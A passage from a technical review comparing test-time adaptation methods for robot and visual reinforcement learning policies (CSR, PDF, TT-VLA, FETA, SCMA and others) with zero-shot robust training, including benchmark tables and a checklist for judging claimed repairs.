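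More recent work follows DFA in asking about named features, but uses the answers to learn a reward function instead of fine-tuning a visual policy. FLEX, introduced in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), relaxes the need for a fixed list of concepts. A user corrects the robot in ordinary language, and a language model adds missing features, broadens narrow ones and removes irrelevant ones. After "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", it might add distance from the laptop as a feature, broaden that to distance from all electronics and remove a feature related to an irrelevant bowl. Demonstrations then determine how much each feature matters.

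Being able to broaden a feature made a clear difference in simulation. On a scale from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible), an earlier method that could only add features scored 1.00 when the correction called for a new feature and 0.59 when it called for broadening an existing one. FLEX did better overall than the other feature-editing methods. However, FLEX needs code to compute each feature, such as the distance to a laptop, so a robot with only a camera would first have to locate the laptop in the image.

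The robot can also ask for feedback itself. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot looks for features that vary widely across a user's demonstrations. If the user carries a cup past a laptop at many different distances, the distance may not matter, or the user may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. The robot tells the user it is uncertain about the distance and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account. In simulation and with a real arm, these targeted requests recovered the user's reward function better than random ones.

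This test would miss the ambiguity in CoinRun. Every successful training run ends with the player at both the coin and the wall, so neither final distance varies, and both features seem to matter to the demonstrator. An engineer with a list of features can check for this separately by looking for pairs that always change together in the training data and asking the user about them first.

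## Adapting with rewards or success signals

In ACE, a person answers one question about the goal. A robot that still receives rewards after deployment, or learns whether each attempt succeeded, gets much more information. It can use this to change which features the policy relies on. For example, SCMA's reward loss restores a missing ball, and Focus-Then-Reuse learns to keep a pole in view. The robot can also correct the policy's actions without changing the features.

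### Updating the set of variables

Causality-guided Self-adaptive Representations (CSR), which Yang and colleagues tested on the cart with changing mass and track friction, takes the first approach. It trains a world model that compresses each image into a vector of latent variables, s_t. The model also has a change factor, θ, a short vector for whatever is special about the current environment, such as its gravity or background colour. In simplified form, the model predicts the image o_t from

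p(o_t | D ⊙ s_t, θ)

where D is a mask of zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. A zero means that the variable has no effect on the image. Other masks record which variables affect the reward and which affect each other. After deployment, CSR has three steps.

1. Record attempts in the target environment, including rewards, and retrain only θ. If the model's error in predicting the next image falls below its final error in the source environment, the old variables are sufficient. The policy takes θ as an input, so it can continue without retraining.
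2. If the error stays too high, add new variables. A search tries different numbers of them and scores each choice by the drop in prediction error, minus a small penalty per variable.
3. Train the enlarged model with a penalty on non-zero mask entries, and remove any variable whose entries all reach zero. Then train the policy further on the model's predictions.

CSR can adapt to new gravity by updating a change factor, because only the value of an existing variable has changed, but it must add a variable for track friction, which the original model didn't include. On CartPole, CSR reached the maximum score of 500 after each change, using 2,000 steps of data for new masses and gravity, 4,000 for friction and 10,000 when the policy also gained new actions. Training from scratch took 50,000 steps. AdaRL, an earlier method that updates a change factor but can't add variables, scored 468, 410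 and 408, respectively.

The pruning step keeps any variable that affects the image, the reward or another variable, including those that describe a video playing behind the walker. CSR therefore removes redundant variables, but the policy still has to learn from rewards to ignore a visible distractor. The test in the first step measures error over the whole image, so CSR could add variables for a new video and overlook a moved coin.

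In the CoinRun test, Yang and colleagues trained agents on 500 easy levels and adapted them to harder ones with new enemies. CSR always added variables, about seven on average. Its redrawn images showed the new enemies, while those of Dreamer and AdaRL did not. Its learning curve stayed above those of the baselines, but the paper gives no final scores. Yang and colleagues did not move the coin in this test. They suggest that a causal model could help with goal misgeneralisation, but leave this to future work.

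The Atari experiments test each method on five games, using four randomly chosen combinations of mode and difficulty. They follow a benchmark that allows 400,000 environment steps, or just under two hours of play. The table gives average scores and standard deviations over five runs.

| Game | EfficientZero | Dreamer | AdaRL | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 557 ± 186 | 1,010 ± 339 | 1,148 ± 126 | 1,587 ± 127 |
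| Bank Heist | 181 ± 91 | 1,314 ± 342 | 1,285 ± 132 | 1,454 ± 179 |
| Crazy Climber | 56,408 ± 13,388 | 68,027 ± 15,629 | 62,565 ± 15,162 | 88,307 ± 18,030 |
| Gopher | 1,083 ± 785 | 5,607 ± 1,983 | 5,360 ± 1,736 | 6,719 ± 1,703 |
| Pong | 6.8 ± 7.3 | 18.0 ± 3.1 | 17.6 ± 2.7 | 19.6 ± 1.1 |

CSR had the highest average in every game, but its lead was clearly larger than the variation between runs only in Alien. The averages also seem to include the first setting, where every method learned from scratch, so they don't measure adaptation alone. Switching off the variables CSR had added gives better evidence that it changes the features. The redrawn images then kept most of the buildings in a climbing game but lost the climber's precise position.

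The search for the number of new variables is slow because each candidate number requires a separate training run. CSR also assumes that the environment stays fixed after it changes, so it isn't designed for lighting or friction that keeps drifting.

### Correcting action scores after each attempt

Retraining a large pretrained policy takes a lot of compute, and two methods from 2026 adapt such policies with far fewer updates. *Test-Time Perturbation Learning with Delayed Feedback for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces one of them, PDF, which freezes the policy and trains a small extra network to adjust the policy's action scores. PDF is meant to fix what the paper calls trajectory overfitting, in which a vision-language-action (VLA) model replays movements from its training demonstrations. When the researchers hid the bowl a robot was supposed to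 grasp, the arm still made much the same movements.

1. At each step, measure how uncertain the policy is. Create up to three altered copies of the camera image, with more copies when uncertainty is higher.
2. For each image, compute the action scores z = h(f) + λg(f), where f is the frozen model's features, h is its original output layer, g is the new network and λ sets the size of the adjustment.
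3. Choose an action by majority vote across the images.
4. When the episode ends, receive its outcome r, such as success, failure or a game score. Update g to make the chosen actions more likely if r is above a baseline b, and less likely if it is below.

The simulator provides the feedback by checking whether the task succeeded. A real robot would need a person or a sensor to do this. The feedback is a single result for the whole episode, so a good grasp counts as part of a failure if the robot later drops the object.

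The paper's abstract reports a gain of 7.4% on LIBERO, but the average improvement across the four suites is 7.25 percentage points in one of its tables and 5.25 in another. The averages differ mainly because the tables list different scores for the unadapted policy, OpenVLA. The second table also separates the effects of voting and feedback (success rates in per cent).

| Version | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
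|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA alone | 85 | 62 | 81 | 56 | 71.0 |
| Voting, no feedback | 80 | 50 | 77 | 56 | 65.8 |
| Feedback, no altered images | 86 | 67 | 81 | 57 | 72.8 |
| Both | 89 | 72 | 85 | 59 | 76.3 |

Voting without feedback made the policy worse, and feedback without altered images added less than two points. The combination did best, perhaps because the altered images gave the new network more varied examples to learn from. However, in another experiment in the same paper, performance generally declined as the number of altered images rose, so the benefit of altering images is uncertain.

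On 57 Atari games, PDF raised the average human-normalised score by 10.3 points, from about 97 to 107. On this scale, 0 is random play and 100 is a human player. Scores rose in 47 games. The biggest gain was 60 points in Boxing, where the actual game score rose only from 92.8 to 100. Human players score so low in Boxing that a small improvement in the game score produces a large normalised gain.

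PDF trained for 50 episodes before each evaluation. Zang and colleagues ran it on the standard LIBERO tasks and Atari games, without changing the scenes or rules. Their results show that success signals can improve an imperfect policy, but not whether they can repair one after a visual change.

PDF mainly changes actions. Because g takes the features as input, it could make the policy rely more on the bowl and less on the gripper's position, but it can't recover information that the frozen features lack. The evidence that feature use changes comes from attention maps, in which attention returns to the target when the image is altered. As the modified Atari games showed, such maps can't establish how a policy uses what it attends to.

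### Learning from progress during the task

PDF can't correct a mistake until the attempt is over. TT-VLA, from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, updates the policy while the robot is still working. (TTT-VLA, the similarly named method by Zhang and colleagues, adapts a prompt and uses no reward.) TT-VLA's feedback comes from VLAC, a pretrained model that looks at the images and the instruction and estimates how much of the task is complete. If p_t is the estimated progress, between 0 and 1, the reward is

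r_t = p_t − p_{t−1}

A movement that raises estimated progress from 0.40 to 0.50 earns 0.10, and one that lowers it to 0.45 earns −0.05. Every eight steps, TT-VLA updates the policy to maximise

min(ρ_t r_t, clip(ρ_t, 0.8, 1.2) r_t)

Here ρ_t is the probability of the chosen action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The clip function limits ρ_t to between 0.8 and 1.2, which removes the incentive to change the action's probability by more than about 20% in one update. This is the PPO objective, except that it uses the immediate reward instead of an estimate of long-term return.

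PPO normally uses a value function V to estimate future reward, but one episode is too little data to train it. Liu and colleagues also show that even an accurate V would be useless here. Without discounting of future rewards, PPO's usual learning signal is the reward plus the change in V. Suppose V is the progress still to be made. A movement that raises progress from 0.40 to 0.50 gives a reward of 0.10 but lowers V from 0.60 to 0.50, so the signal is 0.10 − 0.10 = 0. The same happens at every step, whether the action is good or bad, so the policy would learn nothing. Using only the immediate reward avoids this but penalises useful detours. If the robot has to pull back to get around a pot, and VLAC scores this as lost progress, TT-VLA makes the detour less likely.

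Liu and colleagues tested four VLAs on 15 simulated pick-and-place tasks that differed from the training task. Some changed the starting positions or moved the object mid-episode ("execution"), some changed textures or added image noise ("vision"), and some introduced new objects or wording ("semantics"). The table gives average success rates in per cent before and after adaptation.

| Policy | Execution | Vision | Semantics |
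|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 14.0 → 16.1 | 29.9 → 33.8 | 23.6 → 25.5 |
| OpenVLA | 36.4 → 39.8 | 39.8 → 41.9 | 38.6 → 41.5 |
| OpenVLA-RL | 81.5 → 84.2 | 78.3 → 80.0 | 74.9 → 76.4 |
| TraceVLA | 26.9 → 29.0 | 59.5 → 60.3 | 45.1 → 46.8 |

The gains are small but consistent. The success rate rose in 56 of the 60 combinations of policy and task and never fell. When the object moved mid-episode, Nora's success rate rose from 7.5% to 10.8%, or eight more successes in 240 attempts, which the paper highlights as a relative gain of 44.4%.

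The effect of adaptation depended on the reward signal. On unfamiliar tables, OpenVLA succeeded in about 55% of attempts without adaptation and 57.1% with TT-VLA. Success fell to 52.5% with a method that makes the instruction more predictable to the model, and to 51.4% with one that rewards actions matching a majority vote. Neither signal measures the robot's progress toward finishing the task.

TT-VLA also raised success on nine real tasks with a Franka arm, although each task had only 10 attempts. In one attempt, the arm was carrying a banana away from the plate when estimated progress began to fall, and the adapted policy turned the arm back and completed the task.

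Unlike PDF, TT-VLA updates the policy, through small trainable additions to its weights, so it could change both the features the policy relies on and its actions. The experiments measure only success and don't show which changed. Each episode lasts at most 160 steps, which allows about 20 updates before the original weights are restored for the next attempt. Restoring the weights prevents one bad episode from damaging the next, but the robot has to relearn the same correction each time.

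VLAC is also a visual model, so it may misjudge progress in the same scenes that confuse the policy. Liu and colleagues warn that imperfect rewards could produce unsafe behaviour, and they recommend constrained actions and human oversight. Ji and colleagues point out that an online update can change the robot's next actions before anyone knows the update's consequences.

### When the physics changes

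*Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (Zhao, 2026) tested a walker whose torso became three or five times heavier while the scene looked almost the same. The policy's average return fell to about 26 out of 1,000. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a frozen image encoder detected each shift tested more than 95% of the time, including shifts to torso masses it had not seen before. But knowing that the torso is heavier doesn't reveal which joint to move differently, or by how much.

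The obvious repairs damaged performance with the normal torso. Fine-tuning the whole controller on the heavier walker lowered its normal return by 20.1 points in one set of test episodes and 49.7 in another. This is catastrophic forgetting, in which updates overwrite weights the controller still uses for the original task. Adding one correction network for all situations lowered normal return by 409.9 points, with only modest gains on the heavier walkers.

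Zhao's alternative, Local Expert Growth, leaves the controller unchanged and trains a separate small network, or expert, for each known shift. The encoder compares recent images with typical examples from each environment. If they look normal, the controller acts alone. Otherwise, the expert for the closest match adds a correction:

a = a_base + Δa

Each expert learns from pairs of actions recorded on the heavier walker, a⁺ from a stretch with high return and a⁻ from one with low return. It minimises

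L = max(0, m + d(a, a⁺) − d(a, a⁻))

where d is the distance between two actions and m is a margin. Suppose a_base = 0.2, a⁺ = 0.6, a⁻ = 0.1 and m = 0.1. Without a correction, the loss is 0.1 + 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.4. A correction of 0.3 moves the action to 0.5, and the loss falls to max(0, 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.4) = 0.

The experts gave a reliable improvement with pairs from stretches whose returns differed more, but not with ordinary pairs. Zhao compared the controller with and without the experts on the same 30 random seeds, then repeated the test on 30 new seeds without retraining. The table gives the average change in return, with 95% confidence intervals.

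| Torso | First 30 seeds | Second 30 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | +4.68 (−1.77 to 11.18) | −3.64 (−10.43 to 2.28) |
| Three times heavier | +5.25 (2.12 to 8.61) | +6.91 (3.62 to 9.87) |
| Five times heavier | +5.95 (2.81 to 9.14) | +8.08 (4.65 to 11.36) |

The return improved by a statistically clear margin on the heavier walkers and did not clearly change with the normal torso. However, a gain of 5 to 8 points on a return of 26 leaves the walker far from walking properly. All the results come from one trained controller, so the seeds vary only the test episodes.

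When Zhao weakened the walker's motors to 30% of their normal gearing, the experts lowered return by 17.05, although this result was only marginally significant. Some episodes without the expert had gone fairly well and others very badly, so whether an action counted as "good" or "bad" was mostly luck. The expert had still ranked 78% of the pairs correctly during training, compared with 66% for the successful torso experts, so measuring accuracy on recorded pairs can't replace running the corrected policy.

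If the physics has changed, an error in the predicted outcome can be more informative than a reward. *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot lifting an unevenly weighted bar. A low reward shows only that the lift failed, but the bar's tilt shows which side is heavier. The paper's method, SCOUT, stores its estimate of the hidden physics in a vector q, which both the policy and a dynamics model receive. After each attempt, SCOUT adjusts only q to reduce the prediction error, so the policy can't lose its original skills.

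In simulation, SCOUT needed an average of 2.83 attempts to pick up the bar, compared with 4.96 for a similar policy that didn't adapt. It opened 97% of doors whose hinges and opening direction were ambiguous, compared with 61%. SCOUT needs no rewards after deployment, but it must first train on many objects with different hidden physics. When the bar's centre of mass fell in a range missing from training, SCOUT took 4.56 attempts. It works from 3D point clouds, and Li and colleagues have not tested how it handles perception errors.

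### Choosing between features and actions

In the corridor with a coin and an exit, correcting actions is not always enough. Policy B computes a = 0.1·x1 + 0.9·x2, where x1 is the coin's position and x2 is the exit's, so it mostly follows the exit. With the coin at −1 and the exit at 1, its action is 0.8, but the right action for a player who wants the coin is −1. Adding −1.8 to the policy's action corrects it here. If the coin and exit swap sides, the policy's action is −0.8, and the same correction gives −2.6, although the right action is now 1.

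A correction works in both cases only if it depends on the features. Adding 0.9·x1 − 0.9·x2 turns the policy into a = x1, which is the same as changing its weights to 1 and 0. A correction network can therefore re-weight features if its input includes the coin's position. The latent features of Trinh and colleagues' CoinRun agent probably did not encode that position, so no correction based on them, including PDF's extra network, could have sent the agent to the coin.

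If the policy already follows the coin but a worn motor halves every movement, as in the paddle game, the encoder should stay as it is, because doubling the policy's actions solves the problem.

If the diagnostic tests suggest that the policy is relying on a distractor or ignoring a relevant object, the engineer should change the features or their weights. If they suggest that the physics has changed, it makes more sense to start with the actions or the dynamics model. When both problems are present, the engineer can't tell from rewards alone which part to repair.

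The adapted policy also needs testing in the original environment, whichever part the engineer changes. Keeping the old weights and adding a removable correction is safer than overwriting them, but only if the system can detect when to switch the correction off. In Zhao's tests, a cruder rule for activating experts reduced return under normal conditions by 40.1.

### The cost of feedback

Outside simulation, rewards are hard to obtain and some algorithms that use them are impractical. Liu and colleagues rejected an algorithm that compares several attempts from the same starting point, because a robot can't return the world to its previous state after, for example, knocking over a cup.

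One way to reduce the effort of giving feedback is to ask a person about only a few decisions. *Asking Less, Adapting Better* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for vision-and-language navigation, in which an agent follows written directions through a building. Its method, FETA, asks at most one yes-or-no question per episode.

1. After an episode, measure how uncertain the policy was at each step. Continue only if its uncertainty varied more than in a set share of recent episodes.
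2. Find the step where a small change in the action scores would most affect the uncertainty.
3. Ask whether the action at that step helped the agent reach its goal.
4. If the answer is yes, make the policy more certain at that step. If it is no, make the policy less certain, so that other actions become more likely.

The update is larger when the answer is further from the probability the policy gave the action. Its weight is |r − π|^0.6, where π is that probability and r is 1 for yes and 0 for no. For an action with a probability of 0.9, the weight is 0.94 for a "no" and 0.25 for a "yes".

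In REVERIE, a test in which the agent must find a described object, FETA raised the success rate of the navigation policy DUET in unfamiliar buildings from 47.0% to 68.3% with 2,475 questions. An earlier method, FeedTTA, asked whether each of 3,522 episodes had succeeded and reached 53.9%. Another method, ATENA, reached 62.0% with 2,595 questions. Asking about a specific action seems to help because a failed route can still contain many correct turns. Gains on two other benchmarks were much smaller, at one to three percentage points.

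The simulator generated the answers in these experiments, with "yes" meaning that the action brought the agent closer to the goal. When people judged 90 of the same actions, their answers matched the simulator's 78.9% of the time. Human answers may therefore be accurate enough, since FETA still beat the unadapted policy when 40% of the answers were wrong, and fell below it only when the answers were random. On a real robot, FETA succeeded in 11 of 20 attempts in an office, up from 8, and in 8 of 20 in a laboratory, up from 6.

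FETA takes less work than providing a reward at every step, but the work is still considerable. Answering 2,475 questions at 20 seconds each would take almost 14 hours, and the person has to review the route before judging the action. FETA updates all the policy's weights, so it can change both features and actions, and success rates alone aren't enough to tell these changes apart.

The method also relies on the policy's uncertainty to decide when to ask a question. An agent that confidently runs past the coin in every level might show little variation in uncertainty and rarely prompt a question. An engineer could reduce this risk by also asking about a few randomly chosen episodes.

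## Comparing adaptation with policies trained to ignore distractors

Collecting rewards or answers after deployment takes a lot of effort, and even adapting from unlabelled images takes time. An engineer can avoid both by training the policy to ignore distractors before deployment. Such a policy runs zero-shot with fixed weights, so an adaptation method is worth using only if it performs better.

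### Three ways to train a robust policy

SVEA, a method from 2021, relies on augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images. A common alteration, called overlay, blends the camera image o with a random photograph x:

δ(o) = α·o + (1 − α)·x

With the usual α of 0.5, a pixel that is 0.8 in the camera image and 0.2 in the photograph becomes 0.5. SVEA builds on soft actor-critic, whose critic estimates Q(o, a), the future reward from taking action a after observing o. In simplified form, SVEA trains the critic to minimise

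L = (Q(o, a) − y)² + (Q(δ(o), a) − y)²

The target y is the reward received plus a discounted value estimate, which SVEA computes from the clean image of the next observation. The copies with and without the photograph share this target, so the encoder learns features that lead to the same estimate for both. The policy head trains only on clean images, which keeps learning stable.

SGQN, from 2022, marks the pixels that most affect the critic's estimate, typically 2% to 5% of the image. An extra network attached to the encoder learns to predict which pixels were marked, so the features have to represent them. Because the marks depend on the critic, if the critic has learned to base its estimate on the wall in CoinRun, SGQN would train the encoder to represent the wall.

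*MaDi* (Grooten, Tomilin et al., 2024) puts a small masking network M in front of the encoder. For each video frame o, M outputs a weight between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and the encoder receives M(o) × o. The critic's loss trains the mask along with the encoder. The critic's estimates get worse if the mask hides the pole on the cart, and they vary with the overlaid photograph if the mask leaves the background visible. After training, M's parameters stay frozen, but its output depends on the current frame, so MaDi can dim a pixel in one frame and show it in the next without learning anything from the target environment.

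On six DMControl tasks with full video backgrounds (video_hard), MaDi averaged 664, compared with 481 for SVEA and 175 for soft actor-critic. Without overlay augmentation, MaDi scored only 183, so the mask helped little unless it was trained with augmentation to hide distractors.

Grooten and colleagues also trained a real robot arm to point its camera at a red circle on a monitor, then played videos behind the circle. Near the end of each episode, MaDi earned an average reward of 0.74 per step and SVEA earned 0.47. But MaDi also did better without the videos, earning 1.95 compared with SVEA's 1.18, so each method kept about 40% of its reward when the videos were added. MaDi's lead on this task therefore seems to come from a better policy overall rather than from greater resistance to the videos.

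### One comparison across four kinds of change

Zhou and colleagues compared SCMA with other adaptation methods and with zero-shot policies. The table gives average returns on the five DMControl tasks they used to test SCMA.

| Method | What it learns from in the target environment | Video background | Moving camera | Random colours | A quarter of the image hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCMA | Images, actions and rewards | 841 | 861 | 906 | 895 |
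| SCMA without rewards | Images and actions | 317 | 451 | 646 | 312 |
| PAD | Images and actions | 159 | 703 | 652 | 140 |
| MoVie | Images and actions | 58 | 713 | 196 | 66 |
| SGQN | Nothing (zero-shot) | 748 | 815 | 842 (four tasks) | 276 |
| SVEA | Nothing (zero-shot) | 468 | – | 895 | – |

SGQN's average for random colours leaves out walking. On the other four tasks, SCMA scored 894 with rewards and 650 without.

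With rewards, SCMA has the highest average in every column. Without them, it scores far below SGQN on three of the four changes, even though SGQN never trains in the target environment. On the fourth, occlusion, SCMA leads by 36 points, but both methods do badly. For a robot that receives no rewards, these results favour training a robust policy over any of the three ways of adapting from unlabelled data.

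Even with rewards, SCMA's average lead of 93 points on video backgrounds varies by task. It comes mainly from swinging up the pole (773 to 544), spinning (948 to 822) and standing (953 to 851). SGQN did slightly better on walking, at 739 to 722. SCMA led by 27 points on the ball task, but its standard deviation across three seeds was 114.

Three other methods in the paper learn from data more like SCMA's, because they train with rewards directly in the distracting environment. On video backgrounds, DreamerPro averaged 546, TPC 399 and TIA 155. These scores are better evidence for SCMA than its lead over PAD or MoVie, because they show that rewards and target images alone do not guarantee a high score.

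SCMA's advantage was less clear on simulated robot-arm tasks, where it scored best in half the test settings. In the easier version of a lifting task, it scored 19, while SRM, a zero-shot method that removes random frequencies from its training images, scored 69.

### Why PAD and MoVie do badly here

PAD did much better in its original tests, where the videos left more of the original scene visible. With a video behind the walker, it scored 717 in those tests and 108 in this comparison. PAD's small corrections to the encoder may not be enough when the policy starts out failing badly.

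PAD's adaptation may have added almost nothing on these backgrounds. Grooten and colleagues ran plain soft actor-critic on the same five tasks, and it averaged 148, close to PAD's 159. The scores come from different research groups, so the 11-point difference is weak evidence that adaptation helped.

MoVie's performance depends heavily on the type of change. Its spatial transformers can shift or stretch an image to undo a camera movement, but they cannot remove a video background. On finger spinning, it scored 896 with a moving camera and 2 with a video background. Its loss probably makes the problem worse, because the frozen dynamics model cannot predict changes in the video, so the encoder receives a large error signal that has little to do with the task.

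The camera results are harder to interpret. PAD's average of 703 almost matches MoVie's 713, but a method closely related to PAD did much worse than MoVie in the tests by Yang and colleagues. The two comparisons used different tasks, camera changes and starting policies. Zhou and colleagues do not report how PAD's starting policy performed before adaptation, so we can't tell whether adaptation raised or lowered its score.

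### Copied scores and new runs

Zhou and colleagues took some of the scores in the comparison from earlier papers. For SVEA and Dr. G, another zero-shot method, they copied the published scores. For PAD, MoVie, SGQN, TIA, TPC and DreamerPro, they copied a score if the original test was the same and otherwise ran the method themselves. They do not mark which scores they copied, but they reran TIA, TPC and DreamerPro because the original papers had used different videos. They probably produced the occlusion scores themselves too, since they appear to have designed that test.

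SGQN's scores on video_hard are almost certainly copied, because the same five averages and standard deviations appear in *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The likely common source is SGQN's original paper. In MoVie's camera results, the score for swinging up the pole is 167 in one of the SCMA paper's tables and 196 in another. The average of 713 uses the higher figure.

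Copying reported scores is reasonable when the tests match, but retraining the same method can give quite different scores. The table shows SVEA's returns on video_hard in three papers.

| Task | SCMA paper | T2RD paper | MaDi paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching a ball in a cup | 498 | 403 | 327 |
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 401 | 393 | 453 |
| Spinning an object with a finger | 307 | 335 | 154 |
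| Walker standing | 747 | 834 | 847 |
| Walker walking | 385 | 385 | 526 |
| Average | 468 | 470 | 461 |

The averages agree closely, but scores on individual tasks differ by up to 181 points, and even the ranking of two methods can change. When only the sky is replaced by video (video_easy), SVEA beats SGQN 820 to 741 on these five tasks in the MaDi paper but loses 848 to 897 in the T2RD paper. SCMA's 93-point lead over SGQN's copied score could therefore shrink or grow considerably if one group trained both methods.

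### Newer methods that do not adapt

T2RD, the method from the 2026 paper by Wang, Lin and colleagues, splits the encoder's output into content μ, which the policy uses, and style ε, which it doesn't. Three losses enforce the split. The first makes the content the same for a clean image and an altered copy. The second reconstructs the clean image's features from the altered copy's content and the clean image's style, which penalises any style left in the content. The third is

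L = ‖P(μ′_t, a_t) − μ_{t+1}‖²

where P predicts the next clean image's content from the altered image's content μ′_t and the action a_t. Wang and colleagues added this loss to remove content that is irrelevant to the task, such as the agent's shadow. A shadow that moves with the body may survive it, though, as it can with PAD's inverse dynamics loss.

T2RD had the best score in 9 of 15 DMControl tests. On video_hard it averaged 703, below SGQN's 748 in the same table, mostly because it scored 444 on walking while SGQN scored 739. With random colours, it beat SGQN 924 to 845.

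Augmentation is harder to use with a world model, because an error in the features for one image can grow as the model predicts further ahead. *VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in TD-MPC2, an algorithm that plans with a latent dynamics model. It shifts every training image by a few pixels and overlays photographs on only half of them. The model predicts several steps ahead from these images, and is trained to match each prediction to the features of the real later image without an overlay. Another loss keeps the encoder's features similar for the same frame with and without the photograph.

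In zero-shot tests with seven types of visual change and ten seeds, VIGOR averaged 778 on six DMControl tasks, compared with 752 for SRM, 726 for SVEA and 599 for unmodified TD-MPC2. On four simulated robot-arm tasks, VIGOR averaged 132, SRM 92, SVEA 83 and TD-MPC2 40. In a smaller test on two DMControl tasks, a version that added photographs to every image kept 62% of VIGOR's return, while a version that used no photographs kept 83%. Camera rotations that were absent from training remain difficult for VIGOR.

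*STARWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2026) changes what the world model has to reconstruct. An attention module selects parts of the image, the world model represents those parts, and a separate network handles the rest. The attention module is trained using inverse dynamics and a task that favours features that stay similar over time. STARWM blocks the reconstruction loss from influencing the selection, so the module doesn't learn to select a large background just because it covers many pixels.

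Without rewards to guide its attention, StarWM often missed relevant objects that the robot does not directly control. When a continuous video played in the background, adding reward prediction raised return from 391 to 789 on reaching a fixed target, and from 114 to 304 on catching the ball. StarWM with reward prediction also had the highest overall return across continuous videos and randomly ordered frames. SCMA has the same difficulty with the ball when it lacks rewards, which suggests that the missing information is a more basic problem than the choice between adapting and training in advance. StarWM appears to train with the distracting videos present, so its scores are not zero-shot, unlike those of SGQN and VIGOR.

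Another option is to take a large encoder already trained on many photographs, freeze it, and train only the parts that choose actions. In *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026) tested this in simulated houses, where an agent had to find an object such as a bed. They trained agents in one version of each house, then changed its appearance while keeping the floor plan, object positions and starting points the same.

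TD-MPC2 with frozen features from DINOv2, a pretrained encoder, succeeded in 99% of episodes in the original houses and 83% after every type of change. With encoders trained from scratch, TD-MPC2 fell from 99% to 51% and PPO fell from 94% to 29%. PPO with DINOv2 fell from 92% to 66%. With features from MAE, another pretrained encoder, PPO succeeded in only 25% of episodes after the changes, so pretraining alone is not enough.

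In tests that changed one factor at a time, new materials on the walls, floors and ceilings lowered the average success rate of the eight agent types from 94% to 66%, while clutter had almost no effect. Replacing the target, such as a bed, with a different model of the same kind lowered the success rate of PPO with its own encoder from 94% to 58%, even though it barely changed the distribution of colours in the image. New lighting changed the colours more but did not lower PPO's success rate.

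*The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) had found that, across ten tasks, model-based agents with frozen pretrained features coped no better with new visual conditions than agents that trained their own encoders. Srivastava and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why this earlier result was much less favourable: the agents saw varied colours and sizes during training, many of their scenes looked less like ordinary indoor photographs, and the frozen features passed through only a single linear layer. Nobody has tested these explanations, and the newer study covers just five houses.

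### Delay and unpredictability against the need to anticipate

Supporters of zero-shot policies object that adaptation delays useful work and can change a policy in ways nobody has tested. *Unsupervised Visual Attention and Invariance for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Lian and Yu, 2021) makes a version of this objection to PAD, arguing that nothing guarantees the adapted features will suit the frozen policy head. The paper's alternative, VAI, learns before deployment to extract the moving foreground from images with artificial distractors, and then works immediately without fine-tuning.

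How much the delay matters depends on how long the robot will stay in the new environment. On the pole task, SCMA took 170 episodes to reach 90% of its final return. Suppose its return averaged 300 during that time. SGQN's return would have been 544 per episode, so SCMA would have fallen behind by 170 × 244 = 41,480. SCMA's final return is 229 higher per episode than SGQN's, so it would need about 181 more episodes to make up the difference. On walking, SCMA would never make up the difference because its final score is lower than SGQN's.

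An engineer can limit the unpredictability of adaptation by training SCMA's denoiser on recorded images, then testing and freezing it before the robot resumes work. PAD updates weights while the robot acts, so the engineer can't test the new weights before the robot uses them. A frozen policy keeps the weights the engineer tested, but it can still fail every time the scene contains something new.

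That possibility is the main argument for adaptation, since augmentation has to prepare the policy for the change in advance. VAI uses hand-picked artificial distractors, including coloured boxes, darkened copies of the foreground and optional photographs. In the house experiments, randomly varying the colours and brightness of PPO's training images did not reliably improve performance at the full training budget. Changes in materials caused the largest drop, and varying colours does not create new materials.

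The changes used in training don't have to exactly match the one the policy meets after deployment. Training with overlaid photographs prepared SGQN for videos it had never seen, and it also did well with a moving camera. VIGOR stayed robust when trained with two very different kinds of image alteration instead of the photographs. But overlays don't prepare a policy for occlusion, because they dim the whole scene without teaching the policy what to do when the ball disappears.

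### A checklist for judging a claimed repair

1. Did all the methods learn from the same target data and rewards? If one method receives rewards for 400,000 steps and another receives nothing, the comparison measures the value of that data as well as the method.
2. Is there a zero-shot control? The most informative control is the same policy before adaptation. A strong policy trained to ignore distractors should be included too, because it may make adaptation unnecessary.
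3. Are the seeds paired? Suppose adaptation raises one trained policy from 300 to 350 and another from 700 to 750. The average gain of 50 looks small beside the gap between the policies, but both improved by the same amount. Srivastava and colleagues compared each agent with itself from the same starting points, and Zhao reused the same test seeds with and without the walker's experts.
4. What is the return in the source environment after adaptation? A method that solves the new scene by damaging the old skill is a problem for any robot that has to return.
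5. How did the policy perform during adaptation? The final score omits the failed attempts, the time and any damage along the way.
6. Did the test include more than one kind of shift? MoVie looks competitive with a moving camera and nearly useless with a video background.

SCMA's average of 841 on video backgrounds is a weak result on the first question because SCMA used images and rewards from the target environment, while SGQN used neither and PAD and MoVie had no rewards. The version of SCMA without rewards is a fairer comparison with PAD and MoVie, and its score of 317 still beats both. The methods that trained with rewards in the distracting environment also help, but there is no result for SGQN after further training with the same rewards.

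The paper includes zero-shot policies but gives no score for SCMA's own Dreamer policy before adaptation, so we can't calculate how much the denoiser contributed to its score of 841. The results are averages over three seeds without paired differences, which matters most for the ball and walking tasks, where SCMA and SGQN are close.

The paper also doesn't report the return in the clean environment after adaptation, although removing the denoiser would restore the original system. It does include learning curves during adaptation and the time needed to reach 90% of the final return. It covers four kinds of shift on DMControl, but tests adaptation to each one separately, not in combination.

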